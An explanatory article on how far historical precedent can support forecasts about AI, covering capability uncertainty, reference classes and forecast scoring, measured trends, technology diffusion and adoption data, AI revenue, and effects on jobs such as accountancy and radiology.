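# Predicting the trajectory of AI: which questions precedent can answer and which have no reliable basis

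## Two kinds of question about the future of AI

AI forecasting estimates what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, how quickly people will adopt them, and how they will affect work, the economy and public safety. Governments use these estimates to write rules, and technology companies use them to decide how many data centres to build. Some forecasting questions closely resemble earlier questions about computers or the internet, and the history of those technologies provides much of the answer. Others have no obvious predecessor, and experts disagree about both the answer and how to find it.

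Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this distinction in his May 2026 presentation *AI eats the world*. Under the heading "All AI questions have one of two answers", he listed "What happened the last time that everything changed?" and "No-one knows" (Evans, 2026).

Evans uses "the last time" to mean the last platform shift, the point every 10 to 15 years when investment and new companies in the technology industry move to a new kind of machine or network. He counts four before generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code): mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones. A bank can estimate how many years it will need to build AI into its back office by looking up how long it took with earlier systems, but it has no comparable record for estimating how capable the models of 2029 will be. Evans produces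 two decks a year, and his *Presentations* page lists a successor to this one, *AI Questions*, from November 2026.

### Why "no-one knows"

Evans applies "no-one knows" above all to how much better language models will get. In an earlier edition of *AI eats the world*, Evans (2025) wrote that with PCs, the web and smartphones, "we knew the physical limits of what could happen next year". Someone planning a phone app in 2008 could find out how fast the networks ran and how long the batteries lasted, and could rule out video calls on that basis. Wilson (2026), writing up a talk Evans gave that spring, reports that he concluded that the range of possible outcomes for AI is unusually wide. The 2025 deck illustrates this with statements from two people at Google. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning software with the general intelligence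 of a person, was "afoot", while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that AGI needed several further breakthroughs.

A language model's limits are hard to know in advance, partly because of how developers make it. A model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the actual next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The software shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over trillions of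 tokens. Forecasters call the amount of calculation involved "compute". Afterwards, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a person or a program can grade. During the long first stage, nobody specifies that the model should translate Portuguese or find bugs in code. The model develops such abilities as it learns to predict text, and developers discover many of them by testing the finished model.

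In *Ways to think about AGI*, an essay of 2024, Evans compared this position with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had a theory of gravity and a theory of rockets. They knew why a rocket did not explode, what would happen if they made it 25% bigger, and how far away the moon was. The rocket equation shows what such knowledge buys:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with full tanks ÷ mass with empty tanks)

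An engineer who knows the speed needed to reach the moon can calculate the fuel required before anyone builds a rocket. Evans remarked that Isaac Newton could in principle have done the calculation. He saw no equivalent for language models, since nobody knows why they work so well, how big they can get or how far they have to go.

The analogy combines two unknowns, how the engine works and how far away the moon is, and researchers know more about the first. They have formulas, called scaling laws, for how the loss falls as developers add compute. These serve partly as a rocket equation, although they are fitted to measurements and not derived from a theory of why the models learn. As for the distance, Evans pointed out that nobody can plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and read off when the lines will cross. Scaling laws do not help much here, because nobody has established what loss would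 correspond to human-level work. Some researchers reply that AI is in an empirical phase, as physics was when Galileo made observations that Newton later explained. Evans accepts the comparison but still thinks the problem stands, because observers can see the rocket rise without knowing where the moon is.

Evans also somewhat overstates the contrast with earlier platforms. People who knew a phone's physical limits could tell what it would not be able to do within a year, but not what it would be used for. His 2026 deck lists products that once looked like the future of the internet or the mobile phone, including PointCast, VRML and WAP, and he invites the audience to imagine someone in 1997 asking what the internet would change. So "no-one knows" was a fair answer to many questions about those platforms too. The difference with AI is that it is also a fair answer to questions about raw capability.

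Asking more experts does not remove the difficulty. Evans grants that a survey can accurately measure what AI scientists feel on average, but he denies that the average turns their uncertainty into knowledge, any more than a well-sampled survey of theologians would settle the nature of God. People close to the industry seem to agree on how little they know. Sloan (2026), in *Nobody knows anything*, quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who used those three words to sum up private conversations with laboratory executives, economists and investors. His summary is an impression from dinners and conferences, and it does not separate the questions these people have no answer to from those they merely disagree on.

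In an interview, Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, Evans nevertheless called AI the biggest thing since the iPhone, but "only" that, and expected it to affect employment much as earlier platform shifts did. The show notes to another interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, give the same opinion but compare AI with the internet and mobile. The smartphone is a good guide to AI's effect on jobs only if that effect stays within the range of what smartphones and PCs did to jobs. That depends on how capable the models become, which Evans himself says no-one knows. He reasonably describes his view as a base case. A forecast from precedent about AI's large effects therefore depends on an assumption about capability, whether or not the forecaster states it.

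### What can support an estimate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. They require this because governments act on forecasts, and a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation. They identified three ways a forecaster might try to do so, which they call inductive, deductive and subjective.

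Car insurers estimate risk inductively, from past cases. An insurer cannot know whether a particular 22-year-old will crash, but it can count the crashes of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency or a typical outcome. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that class. If 600 out of 10,000 of the drivers made a claim last year, the base rate is 6%. The insurer can refine the class by age, city or type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of data might change such an estimate by about 20%. Here that would mean a range from roughly 5% to 7%, which an insurer can tolerate.

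Estimating the risk that an asteroid will end civilisation also requires deduction, because there is no record of such an event. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which they use to model how frequency falls as energy rises. They extend that relation to impacts larger than any recorded. They then use nuclear test data and physics to work out how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together, these steps give a probability for the catastrophe. The method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn against applying it to questions about technology and government.

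A subjective estimate is a guess based on the forecaster's own judgement, such as a racing fan's odds on the Kentucky Derby. The fan does not have to justify the odds, and listeners can accept or ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that judgement is worthless. A good hunch about a horse race presumably draws on past races or some understanding of horses, even if the fan cannot explain it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, a subjective estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, even though the forecaster does not have to show it.

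Induction has a weakness that philosophers and forecasters call the reference class problem. The same event belongs to many classes, and no rule determines which one is correct. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent 20 years measuring the accuracy of forecasts, illustrated this with "Grexit", the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat Grexit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion.

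Suppose that 30% of comparable debt negotiations collapse, 5% of states in a serious treaty dispute withdraw, and 10% of countries in a banking crisis convert their currency by force. The base rate for Grexit is then 30%, 5% or 10%, depending on the class. If the forecaster counts only departures from the euro, it is zero. Greece stayed in the euro, which is consistent with all of these figures, so the outcome could not show which class was right.

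The same problem arises with software. Evans's 2026 deck compares Uber's growth relative to New York's taxis with Airbnb's growth relative to American hotels, with the remark that software sometimes eats the world and "sometimes it only nibbles". Both companies used the web and smartphones to let new suppliers compete with an established trade. A forecaster who knew only that and used taxis as the precedent for hotels would have expected far too much disruption.

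Despite this problem, Tetlock defends the use of reference classes, even for events as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union or the Arab Spring. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and they arrange cases along a spectrum from coin tosses through car accidents to geopolitics. In their view, the similarity that matters is between the process behind the new event and the process behind the old ones. They disagree with Tetlock about the far end of the spectrum, where they place human extinction caused by AI.

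### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate may still point to a good record. Tetlock's research identified superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Measuring such a record takes care, because the outcome cannot prove a single forecast of 70% right or wrong.

One measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70% chance is well calibrated if seven of them happen. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. In the example, the squared gap is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for each of the seven events that happened and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49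 for each of the three that did not, so the score is 0.21.

A rival who says 50% every time, which takes no knowledge, scores 0.25. A rival who says 90% every time also scores 0.25, because overconfidence cancels the advantage of knowing that the events were likely. Someone who could tell the events apart, and who gave 90% to the seven that happened and 20% to the other three, would score 0.019. Measuring calibration alone would miss much of that difference, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by repeating the base rate.

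Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers minimise the same quantity when they train a language model. A forecaster who is certain and wrong, giving a probability of zero to an event that then happens, receives an infinite penalty.

A good forecasting score in one field need not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, and they see no reason to believe it. Scores are also poor at revealing errors about rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. For an event with a true chance of one in a million, that forecaster is wrong by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities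 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that identifying the better forecaster would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score, which squares errors and so makes this small gap almost disappear. No human forecaster has a record nearly that long. Scores are therefore most useful for events that happen fairly often and resolve fairly soon.

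### Measured trends

Evans's two answers leave out measured curves, which many AI forecasters rely on heavily. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, put the doubling time at five to seven months. A forecaster who simply continues the curve is relying on its regularity alone, without a comparison to smartphones or a theory of why models improve.

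Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania released a preprint arguing that the apparent exponential was really an S-curve about to flatten. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, released models that kept to the exponential. FAI cites this in support of its view, as an example of "exponential blindness", the habit of underestimating growth that compounds.

The new models were good evidence against a plateau at that date. They were much weaker evidence about where the curve would be several years later, because the early part of an S-curve is nearly exponential whatever its ceiling. The standard S-curve, the logistic, is L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, r the growth rate and m the midpoint in time. Long before the midpoint, it is almost identical to the exponential L × e^(r(t − m)). At a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below that exponential,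 a gap that ordinary measurement error can hide. Early data therefore fit a low, near ceiling about as well as a high, distant one.

Even if task length can grow without limit, a small uncertainty about its doubling time makes forecasts much less certain within a few years. If task length doubles every seven months, it rises about 3.3-fold in one year and 380-fold in five, while doubling every five months gives about 5.3-fold and 4,100-fold. Evans's 2025 deck lists drawing straight lines on logarithmic charts, where steady doubling looks like a straight line, among the habits of people in a bubble, a warning that applies more strongly to five-year forecasts than to one-year forecasts.

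Whether a trend is a third kind of basis depends on how one counts. In Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme it would be inductive, since it uses past observations. But twenty points on one curve are repeated measurements of a single case, unlike twenty drivers, who are independent cases. A proper reference class would be other technologies that had improved at a steady rate for several years, and the base rate would be the share that kept improving at that rate for as long again. There is separate reason to trust a trend when people have extrapolated it repeatedly and later measurements have matched their predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this, since they think a record of predicting AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, is some evidence of future success at it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models, and they worry that scores are far removed from anything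 that matters outside the test.

### Three tests

A forecast has a reliable basis when the forecaster can use a reference class, a tested trend or a theory to justify it to a skeptic. Three tests help determine whether a forecast has such a basis.

1. Are there enough similar past cases?
2. Is the same mechanism still at work?
3. Has anyone checked earlier forecasts of this kind against outcomes?

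Car insurance passes all of them easily. Evans's platform shifts do less well on the number of cases, because there are only four. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for small samples, estimates the chance that a pattern will hold again. If the pattern has held in s of n cases, the chance is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A pattern that held in all four earlier shifts would have a 5 in 6 chance of holding again, or about 83%, which leaves a 1 in 6 chance of an exception. If it had held in 40 out of 40 cases, the chance of an exception would be 1 in 42. A forecaster can enlarge the class by adding electricity or the steam engine, but these cases resemble AI less.

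Whether the mechanism behind past cases still operates can matter more than the number of cases. Companies adopting AI still have to set budgets, retrain staff and connect new software to old. Much the same work slowed the adoption of earlier tools, so precedent keeps some force there even though the technology is new. Scientists can extrapolate beyond the asteroid sizes they have observed because the physics is constant. A trend in AI performance is harder to extrapolate because it depends on developers continuing to find more compute and better methods, and a long run of past doublings does not guarantee either.

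Comparison with outcomes is the check that long-range AI forecasts most often lack, because the forecast dates have not arrived. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and he was wrong. Evans, who cites the forecast, calls it a basic fallacy to infer from such failures that today's experts must be wrong too. A poor record is a reason to give less weight to similar forecasts, but it is not evidence for the opposite forecast.

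## How fast will companies and households adopt AI?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention. Economists have measured it since 1957, when Zvi Griliches plotted the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed and found that it followed an S-curve. Edwin Mansfield did the same in 1961 for twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the record to 31 technologies over two centuries. Forecasters of AI adoption can therefore draw on dozens of cases, compared with the four platform shifts that Evans uses. Many of these technologies took decades to spread, and economists have studied the reasons especially closely for electricity.

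### Why factories waited for electricity

*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* describes how the Stanford economist Paul David in 1990 used the history of electricity to explain why companies had bought computers for years with little visible effect on productivity. David pointed out that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. Two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories.

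*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how many factory owners first added electricity without changing the layout they had used for steam. In that layout, a steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The owners used an electric motor to turn one section of shafting, which drove a group of machines. This system, called group drive, kept the shafts, the belts and the building designed around them.

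The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant and alter one department while the rest kept running. American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

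Many factory owners switched to unit drive only when they built new plants in the 1920s, mainly because their old factories still worked and replacing them did not pay. Electricity already supplied just over half of factory power in 1919, when the productivity surge began. Measured by share of power, adoption was half complete before most of the benefit arrived.

David and Wright warn against crediting electricity alone for the productivity gains of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. The decade also brought heavy investment in new plant. Electricity is good evidence that productivity gains come late, but a poor guide to how long they take, because immigration law and the investment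 climate also affected the timing.

### Measured lags

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink and colleagues, using more technologies and newer data, found an average of 41 years. Both studies measure the time until a technology arrives in a country, not until most people there have it, and the researchers infer that time from the curve of later use. The averages combine rich and poor countries, so they overstate the delay in a country such as the United States.

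| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These estimates from Fink and colleagues show much shorter lags for recent digital technologies. Other recent technologies were slower, with solar power taking 56 years and electric cars 37. The electric-car figure counts from a 1973 General Motors prototype, and an earlier starting date would lengthen it. For 4G, the researchers counted people within range of a signal, whether or not they owned a phone that could use it. They also discarded 43% of their country-and-technology pairs because the estimates were implausible or imprecise.

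Fink and colleagues fitted a separate line to technologies invented after 1990. Extending it to a technology invented in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, gives a lag of less than two years. The line is based on only three generations of mobile network, so it deserves little weight by itself, but a short lag is plausible for a service that people can open in a browser. How much people will use AI once they have it, which Fink and colleagues call the intensive margin, is a harder question than when it will arrive. The record on use is less encouraging, since developing economies used the 31 technologies at only about 53% of the intensity of advanced ones.

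### Absorb, innovate, disrupt

Evans describes three steps by which the use of a technology deepens. Companies first absorb it, using it to do old things better. Later they innovate, doing things that were impossible before. Finally, someone disrupts the market by redefining the problem that the product solves. In these terms, group drive was absorption and unit drive was innovation.

One of his examples is the grocery barcode, introduced in 1974. At first it automated a task that shops already did, but automated inventory management then let American supermarkets stock about five times as many products. The change in recorded music went further. Downloads let people get music without buying a CD, while streaming was based on a different idea, having access to all the music there is.

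Forecasters can use the sequence to predict the order in which AI will be adopted. Coding, marketing, customer support and back-office work should come early, since companies can see at once what to automate there. Evans notes that an accountant who saw the first software spreadsheet knew what it was for, while a lawyer could only admire it. But he puts question marks after "innovate" and "disrupt" and gives no dates for any of the steps. Forecasters also can't use the sequence to identify which companies will lose their business, as his contrast between taxis and hotels showed.

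### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on this history in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* to argue that AI will have profound effects but that the speed of human and institutional change will limit how soon these come. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they separate four stages: developers improve the models, companies build products from them, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model speeds up the first stage but does much less for the last, where the obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century equipment, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In slides for a talk on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects transformative effects to come "over decades".

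Some of the essay's evidence comes from settings where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals would behave, such as criminal risk scoring and insurance. Most of the organisations still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. The software company Epic had built a hospital tool to detect sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

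They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A developer can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. ChatGPT itself reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

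*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) makes the opposing case. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT on a phone without asking anyone. Nobody has to buy a machine or rebuild a factory. The group adds that AI is general and similar enough to a person that users can fit it into their work almost trivially, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

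In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a truly capable AI would be much easier to bring into a firm than a new employee. It could read all the company's messages and documents in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could start another without the risk of a bad hire. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately. Patel calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope" and argues that companies were slow to adopt the models of 2025 because the models lacked abilities that most jobs require.

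The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of AI. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Different definitions of use could account for much of the gap. Byrnes's comparison is also weaker than it looks, because foreign doctors and lawyers often need years to requalify, and an AI system would face similar licensing and liability questions.

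Patel's argument still reveals a limit of the precedent, because an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it and an AI agent might. Slow adoption of today's models is therefore weak evidence of how fast firms would adopt models that could do the installation work themselves. In 2026 people still did much of that work. Evans remarks that automation "takes a lot of manual labour" and points to the consultants and outsourcing firms that companies hire for it. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, because earlier users had to wait for PCs or dial-up connections to get cheaper.

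### Adoption in 2026

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 the share was about 10%, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the measured share. Under the new wording, the Census figure was 17.3% that month and 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

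The underlying speed of adoption hardly changed. On an S-curve that ends at 100%, the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow by a constant percentage each year. The odds rose from 0.038 to about 0.11 in a little over two years under the old wording, and from 0.21 to 0.33 in 46 weeks under the new wording, which is roughly 65% a year in both cases. This estimate is rough because each series has only two readings, but it gives no sign that the much better models of 2026 made firms adopt AI faster.

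Short stretches of these data can mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart from the same survey titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart a year later. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the adoption rate under the new wording rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The series broke again on 19 October 2026, when the bureau, following an executive order, began asking businesses about "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

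Large firms led in adopting AI, as they did with many earlier technologies. Firms with five to nine employees had an adoption rate of 21.1%, about half that of the largest size group. But the rate was slightly higher, at 23.3%, among firms with one to four employees.

Other counts of business use are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. That figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards, and they may not be representative of American businesses as a whole. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Census Bureau gives every firm equal weight regardless of size,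 which keeps its figure low because small firms are by far the most numerous.

A firm counts as a user in all these surveys even if its staff rarely use the software. The same executives spent an average of only 1.5 hours a week using AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) reported that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, while 16% used it daily. Forecasters who count occasional users will therefore think adoption is much further along than those who count only daily users.

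Households show a similar gap. In May 2026 Evans described consumer use as widespread but shallow. He said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about 5% of whom paid. At least 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of under three a day.

By one often-cited comparison, generative AI spread faster than the PC, with 40% of US adults using it within two years of the first mass-market product, against 20% within three years for PCs. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a PC cost far more and that most people used AI infrequently. In August 2024, when the 40% figure was measured, AI use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is fair, but if a few minutes of AI use had already changed a business, its owners would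 expect to see some effect in their accounts.

So far, most companies have seen no effect from AI on profit or productivity. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reported that 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

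Software is a sharper test, because models write code well and programmers adopted them early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade customers to use it. This looks much like a factory that bought motors but kept its shafts. Patel could answer that models cannot do the remaining steps yet, and the figures do not rule that out.

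The 2026 data show wide use of AI but little measured gain. This pattern is consistent with a late payoff, as happened with electricity, and equally consistent with AI never raising profits much. The only reason to favour a late payoff is that many earlier technologies eventually paid off.

### Revenue

Forecasters did much worse on spending. AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, or the latest four weeks' multiplied by 13. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion on this measure by the end of 2026. The total was already $100 billion by July, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Even *AI 2027*, which its readers took as an aggressive scenario, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September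 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The previous year's forecasts were also too low. In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI would reach about $17 billion a year later. It reached $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from the 2024 baseline. The survey's organisers had given her a figure of $4.5 billion, but a friend who looked into it thought $6.4 billion was closer. Her forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.8-fold, which would have given $24 billion from the higher baseline. If the higher baseline is right, bad data explain about half the miss and faster growth explains the rest.

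Revenue could grow faster than adoption because surveys count adopters, while revenue also depends on how much each one spends. From December 2025 to July 2026, revenue more than tripled, even though the later total leaves out xAI. The share of US firms using AI grew by only about 40% over eleven months. The comparison is rough because revenue also comes from consumers and other countries, but existing customers must have been spending much more. The Census Bureau counts a firm that buys one subscription the same way as a firm that hands most of its programming to AI agents. Evans's deck shows coding as the largest category of enterprise AI spending in March 2026, which is consistent with heavy use in a few places.

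Changing prices make revenue harder to forecast. Evans estimates that running models becomes 50 to 100 times more efficient each year. If developers passed all of that gain on to customers, people would have to use 50 to 100 times as much AI just to keep spending level. Revenue depends on usage, which is rising very fast, multiplied by price, which may fall very fast, so a modest error in either can change the forecast several-fold. A shortage of computing capacity kept prices up in 2026, and nobody knows how long it will last. Evans offers mobile data as a precedent for what may follow. Traffic grew enormously after 2010, but companies other than the mobile operators built the applications and captured most of the value. This precedent concerns who will eventually keep the money and doesn't help predict how much customers will spend next year.

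Many of the same forecasters correctly predicted the slower effects of AI. Todd writes that most of them expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and that none has come. But they underestimated how much AI would be used at work. Most members of the LEAP forecasting panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

### What precedent supports

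A forecaster can project the share of firms using AI by extending the Census curve. If every firm eventually adopts AI, and the odds that a firm uses it grow by 65% a year, the share would reach about 50% at the end of 2028. If only half of firms ever adopt it, the same two readings give about 41%. Doubling the assumed ceiling therefore changes the forecast for two years ahead by only nine percentage points. The new survey wording and the small number of readings add some uncertainty.

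Precedent also suggests that large firms will mostly adopt AI before small ones, and that firms will use it for obvious tasks before building new kinds of business around it. Judging by past technologies, the likely obstacles are retraining, redesigning work, legal responsibility and old systems that still work. Precedent also gives good reason to expect productivity gains to trail use, probably by years, but the delay varied too much between past technologies to predict a precise date. These expectations would be weaker if models began to install themselves. Early signs of that would include software releases catching up with the growth in code and companies adopting AI without consultants.

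No comparable set of cases exists for predicting how fast spending will grow. For December 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the three companies was $110 billion, with a 60% chance of a figure between $60 billion and $300 billion. Todd's median for the leading developers was $225 billion, which he now suspects is too high. Cotra's range is too wide to be of more than limited use to a company planning data centres, but the earlier misses don't justify a much narrower one.

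## Will AI replace jobs or change them?

Forecasters have few precedents for AI revenue but many for AI's effect on jobs, because machines have been taking over human tasks for more than two centuries. The outcomes of those cases differed, however. Evans contrasts elevator attendants, whose occupation vanished, with accountants, whose numbers grew while computers took over their arithmetic.

### Attendants and accountants

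In the first half of the 20th century, attendants in large American buildings worked the elevator doors and brought the car level with each floor. The United States had roughly 90,000 attendants in 1950, the year Otis launched the Autotronic, an elevator that passengers could run by pressing a button. Hardly any attendants were left by 1990, but the decline took decades even though the machine could do the whole job.

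Accountants and auditors grew from about 0.7% of American workers in 1950 to more than 1% by 2000. Over the same period, their employers bought mainframes, PCs and spreadsheets, which did the adding and copying that used to fill much of an accountant's day.

Evans explains the difference by separating the task from the job. An elevator attendant did little besides stop the car at the right floor. An accountant's clients also paid for judgement about what the figures meant, and that work remained after software took over the arithmetic. But Evans warns that software is only one of the factors behind the data on accountants. Tax law and auditing rules also became more complicated, so the growth doesn't prove that computers created the extra work.

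Automation rarely eliminates an entire occupation. The economist James Bessen examined the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and concluded that automation had eliminated only one by 2010, elevator attendants, which gives a base rate of about 0.4% over 60 years. Many other occupations shrank but survived, and their survival did little to help the workers who lost their jobs.

### When cheaper work creates more work

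DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury, describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, and it can make workers more productive, which may increase demand for them. Which effect is larger in a given occupation depends largely on how much labour AI saves and on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

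Suppose, with invented numbers, that the accountants in a town prepare 1,000 tax returns a year. Each return takes ten hours at $80 an hour and has $200 of other costs, so it sells for $1,000. New software costs $20 per return and cuts the work to six hours. If competition forces the accountants to pass on the whole saving, the price falls to $700. If the price elasticity of demand is e, the town then buys 1,000 × 0.7^(−e) returns.

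| Price elasticity (e) | Returns sold | Hours of work | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,195 | 7,171 | −28% |
| 1 | 1,429 | 8,571 | −14% |
| about 1.43 | 1,667 | 10,000 | none |
| 2 | 2,041 | 12,245 | +22% |

If the price elasticity of demand is 1, the accountants' total hours fall, because labour per return drops by 40% while the price drops by only 30%. Keeping all their hours would require an elasticity of about 1.43, or higher if the firms kept part of the saving as profit.

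Elasticity also changes over time, as Bessen showed with American cotton weaving. During the 19th century, machines removed about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew, because people who had owned very few clothes bought far more as cloth became cheap. By the 20th century most people had enough cloth, so further price cuts raised sales much less and employment fell. A forecaster using weaving as a precedent would therefore reach opposite conclusions about employment depending on which century they looked at.

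### The radiologist forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

American hospitals were short of radiologists in 2025, so a medical graduate who had followed Hinton's advice would have missed a very good job market. Radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, according to an article by Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. The *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

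Hinton inferred the fate of a job from a forecast about one capability. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, performing procedures and supervising scans. If AI had taken over all the reading and nothing else, each scan would still have needed 64% as much labour, and a rise of about 56% in the number of scans would have kept every radiologist busy.

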